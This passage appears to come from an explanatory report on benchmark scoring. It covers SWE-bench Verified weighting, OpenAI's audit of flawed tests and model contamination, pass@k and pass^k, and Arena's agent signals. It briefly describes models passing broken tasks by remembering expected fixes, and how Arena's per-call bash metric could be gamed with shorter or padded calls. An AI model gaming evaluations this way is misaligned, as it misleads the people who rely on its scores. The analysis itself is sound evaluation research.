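The 500 items come from 12 Python repositories. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 231 items, or 46%. The mathematics library SymPy is second with 75, while seaborn supplies two and Flask one.

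If all repositories counted equally, Django's weight would fall from 46% to 8%. A model that solves 80% of the Django items and 60% of those in every other repository would score 61.7% instead of 69.2%. The change is proportional to the gap between a model's solve rate on Django and its solve rate on the rest, so two models with similar totals could change places if one was much better at Django.

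Weighting repositories equally would cause a worse problem, because the single Flask item would be worth 8.3 percentage points. Weighting each item by $1/\sqrt{n}$, as METR does for task families, would give Django 24% of the total weight and the Flask item 1.6%.

The plain mean is right for a claim about these 500 issues, but it is harder to defend as a measure of Python programming in general. This is because Django's share of the issues depends on how many of its fixes passed the benchmark's filters, which is different from how much people work on Django or with it.

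Evaluators don't always use the same items, either. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 items, the ones it could validate on its own systems, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A model that solves 400 of these scores 82.6%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 80.0% to 83.2%. A gap of a point or two between Epoch's figure and a developer's may come from the missing items.

### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

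OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, then stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and models' exposure to the answers during training.

OpenAI had engineers audit 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), which make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. Most of the flawed problems had tests that were too narrow, so a solution can fail because of a single difference in naming. For example, a problem from the code checker Pylint requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem's description.

 

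Other tests covered more than the task description did. One change to SymPy fixed three separate issues, and the benchmark item built from it describes only one of them but tests all three. An agent that correctly fixes only the described issue scores 0.

Items that every model fails can't change the ranking, but flawed items become more harmful once models have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on the project's release notes to work out an unstated requirement. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

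OpenAI also tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had already seen the benchmark's items. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some items.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, for only five months. OpenAI reported that the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI's July audit found about 30% of these tasks to be broken, and that OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

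These two figures imply that the best model passed at least a third of the broken tasks, since it left only about 20% of all tasks unsolved. The tests for the broken tasks it passed may accept wrong solutions, or the model may remember the expected fixes.

Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks but not the labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't recalculate the rankings with the flawed items removed.

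### Several attempts at the same task

Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators run each item several times. Suppose an agent has a probability $p$ of success on each attempt, and attempts are independent. Two common measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

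With $p = 0.7$ and $k = 4$, pass@4 is 0.992 and pass^4 is 0.240.

Both measures rise with $p$, so they always rank agents the same way on a single item, but they can rank them differently over many items. In the next table, agent X has a 70% chance of success on every item, while agent Y always solves 70% of the items and never solves the others.

| Measure | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate (pass@1) | 0.700 | 0.700 |
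| pass@4 | 0.992 | 0.700 |
| pass^4 | 0.240 | 0.700 |

Running more attempts makes the average success rate more precise but doesn't change its expected value. Pass@k and pass^k lack this invariance. Increasing $k$ raises pass@k and lowers pass^k, so two scores on either metric are comparable only if they use the same $k$.

An evaluator can run more than $k$ attempts and still report the measure for $k$. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts, the share of groups of $k$ attempts in which all succeed is an unbiased estimate of pass^k:

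$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If six of eight attempts succeed, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only successes, so the estimated chance that all $k = 4$ attempts succeed is 0.21. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 0.32, which is too high on average. Similarly, the estimate of pass@k is one minus the share of groups of $k$ in which every attempt fails.

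The right measure depends on how people will use the agent. If a program can check the answers, as it can for many proofs, a user can run four attempts and keep one that works, so pass@4 is relevant. An agent that handles customer refunds has to work every time, so pass^4 is more relevant. Guessing also scores better under pass@k. On a question with four options, a blind guess succeeds 25% of the time, but blind guessing has a pass@4 of 68%, so a correction for guessing would have to use 68%.

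Artificial Analysis mostly uses the average success rate, but AA-AnalystAgent, a test outside its index, uses pass^5 with five attempts, so a single failure turns an item's score from 1 to 0. GDP.pdf applies a similar rule to the criteria within an answer. Its 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria in total, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 13 criteria would pass only about half the time.

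One advantage of this strict rule over partial credit is that an attempt's result stays the same when an editor splits one criterion into two that together require the same thing, whereas an average over criteria would change.

Princeton University's *Methodology* defines an agent's overall reliability as the unweighted mean of its consistency, predictability and robustness. Splitting any one of these into two separate measures would reduce the weight of each of the others from a third to a quarter.

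### Arena's agent signals

Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked models as agents, without asking users to vote between two answers. It assigns a random model to each session and measures what happens while people work with it. According to Arena, the current index averages four signals with equal weights: how often users confirm that a task is done, whether they praise more than they complain, steerability, and reliability with bash, a language for giving commands to a computer. Arena originally included a fifth signal, calls to tools that don't exist. Dropping it raised the weight of each of the others from 20% to 25%.

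A model's score on a signal is its average result minus the average across all models. If three models complete 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks, their scores are +10, 0 and −10. Adding a fourth model that completes 80% raises the average from 60% to 65%, so the first three now score +5, −5 and −15. All three scores fall by the same amount, so their order can't change.

Adding a new model can change the existing models' scores but not their order, at least under the formula Arena published in June. Yet Arena warns on its help page that rankings can shift when a new model joins, and compares this to chess getting harder when a stronger player enters. The order can still change because Arena gives recent sessions more weight.

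Two of the signals originally had a more serious fault. Steerability measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Arena explained on September 30 that a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and a model that was right the first time earned no credit.

Suppose two models each take 100 turns. Users correct model A twice, and it fixes one of the two mistakes. They correct model B 20 times, and it fixes 15.

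| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of corrected mistakes that the model fixed | 50% | 75% |
| Share of turns that needed no correction | 98% | 80% |
| Mistakes left unfixed | 1 | 5 |

The old kind of score ranks B first, although A left fewer mistakes unfixed. It also undermines the random assignment of models to sessions. The mistakes aren't comparable even when random assignment makes the sessions comparable, because a strong model may fail only on the hardest requests, where a correction is less likely to help.

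The new Steerability score covers every turn that Arena can judge, so getting things right the first time counts toward it. Repeated corrections still lower the score more than a single correction that the model acts on immediately. The middle row of the table shows a simplified version of the score that leaves out this difference.

Bash Recovery had the same fault. It counted how many turns a model took to recover after a failed command, so it ignored sessions without failures. Any later command that succeeded also counted as a recovery, even if it had nothing to do with the failure. On October 12 Arena replaced this signal with Bash Reliability, which measures failures per call, so a flawless session now helps a model. An AI judge also replaced the simple rules for detecting failures, which had sometimes flagged empty searches and missed hidden errors. (One answer on Arena's help page,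 last updated on November 18, still describes both signals in the old way.)

Failures per call depends on how an agent divides its commands into calls, a weakness that Arena doesn't mention but that we can infer from the definition. If an agent does a job in five calls and one fails, its failure rate is 20%. If it does the same job in ten calls and makes the same mistake, the rate is 10%, even though the user gets the same result.

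Combining commands into one call raises the share of calls that fail. If each command has an independent 2% chance of failing and the agent doesn't fix errors within a call, a one-command call fails 2% of the time and a five-command call fails 9.6% of the time. A developer could improve the score by training a model to make shorter calls or to add harmless ones, such as listing the files in a folder.

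Counting failures per task instead would remove this incentive. Long tasks would produce more failures, but random assignment should give every model a similar mix of long and short tasks. The count would still depend on whether the judge treats several errors in one call as one failure or several, so the share of tasks with any failure might be safer.

### Benchmarks and requirements compared

The table below applies five requirements to these benchmarks and the ones examined earlier. It covers the ranking of models, not their exact scores. It takes the models' answers as fixed, so it doesn't cover how models respond to reworded questions or shuffled options. "Depends" means a change can alter the ranking, but this is a fault only for some claims about what the score means. A "part" is a subject, repository, component or signal.

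| Benchmark and rule | New unit for one part | Part divided in two | Item copied | Results reordered | Model added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, mean over questions | Depends | Meets | Violates | Meets | Meets |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2, mean of normalised scores | Depends | Violates | Violates | Meets | Meets |
| HELM's earlier leaderboards, mean win rate | Meets | Violates | Violates | Meets | Violates |
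| HELM Capabilities, mean score | Depends | Violates | Violates | Meets | Meets |
| MTEB, Borda count | Meets | Violates | Violates | Meets | Violates |
| METR's time horizon | Meets | Violates | Violates | Meets | Meets |
| Chatbot Arena, step-by-step Elo (2023) | Meets | Meets | Depends | Violates | Violates |
| Arena's text leaderboard, Bradley–Terry | Meets | Meets | Depends | Meets | Violates |
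| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Violates | Meets if the halves share the old weight | Violates | Meets | Violates, through AA-Briefcase |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Violates | Violates | Violates | Meets | Depends |
| SWE-bench Verified, mean over items | Depends | Meets | Depends | Meets | Meets |
| Arena's agent index | Violates | Violates | Depends | Depends | Meets |
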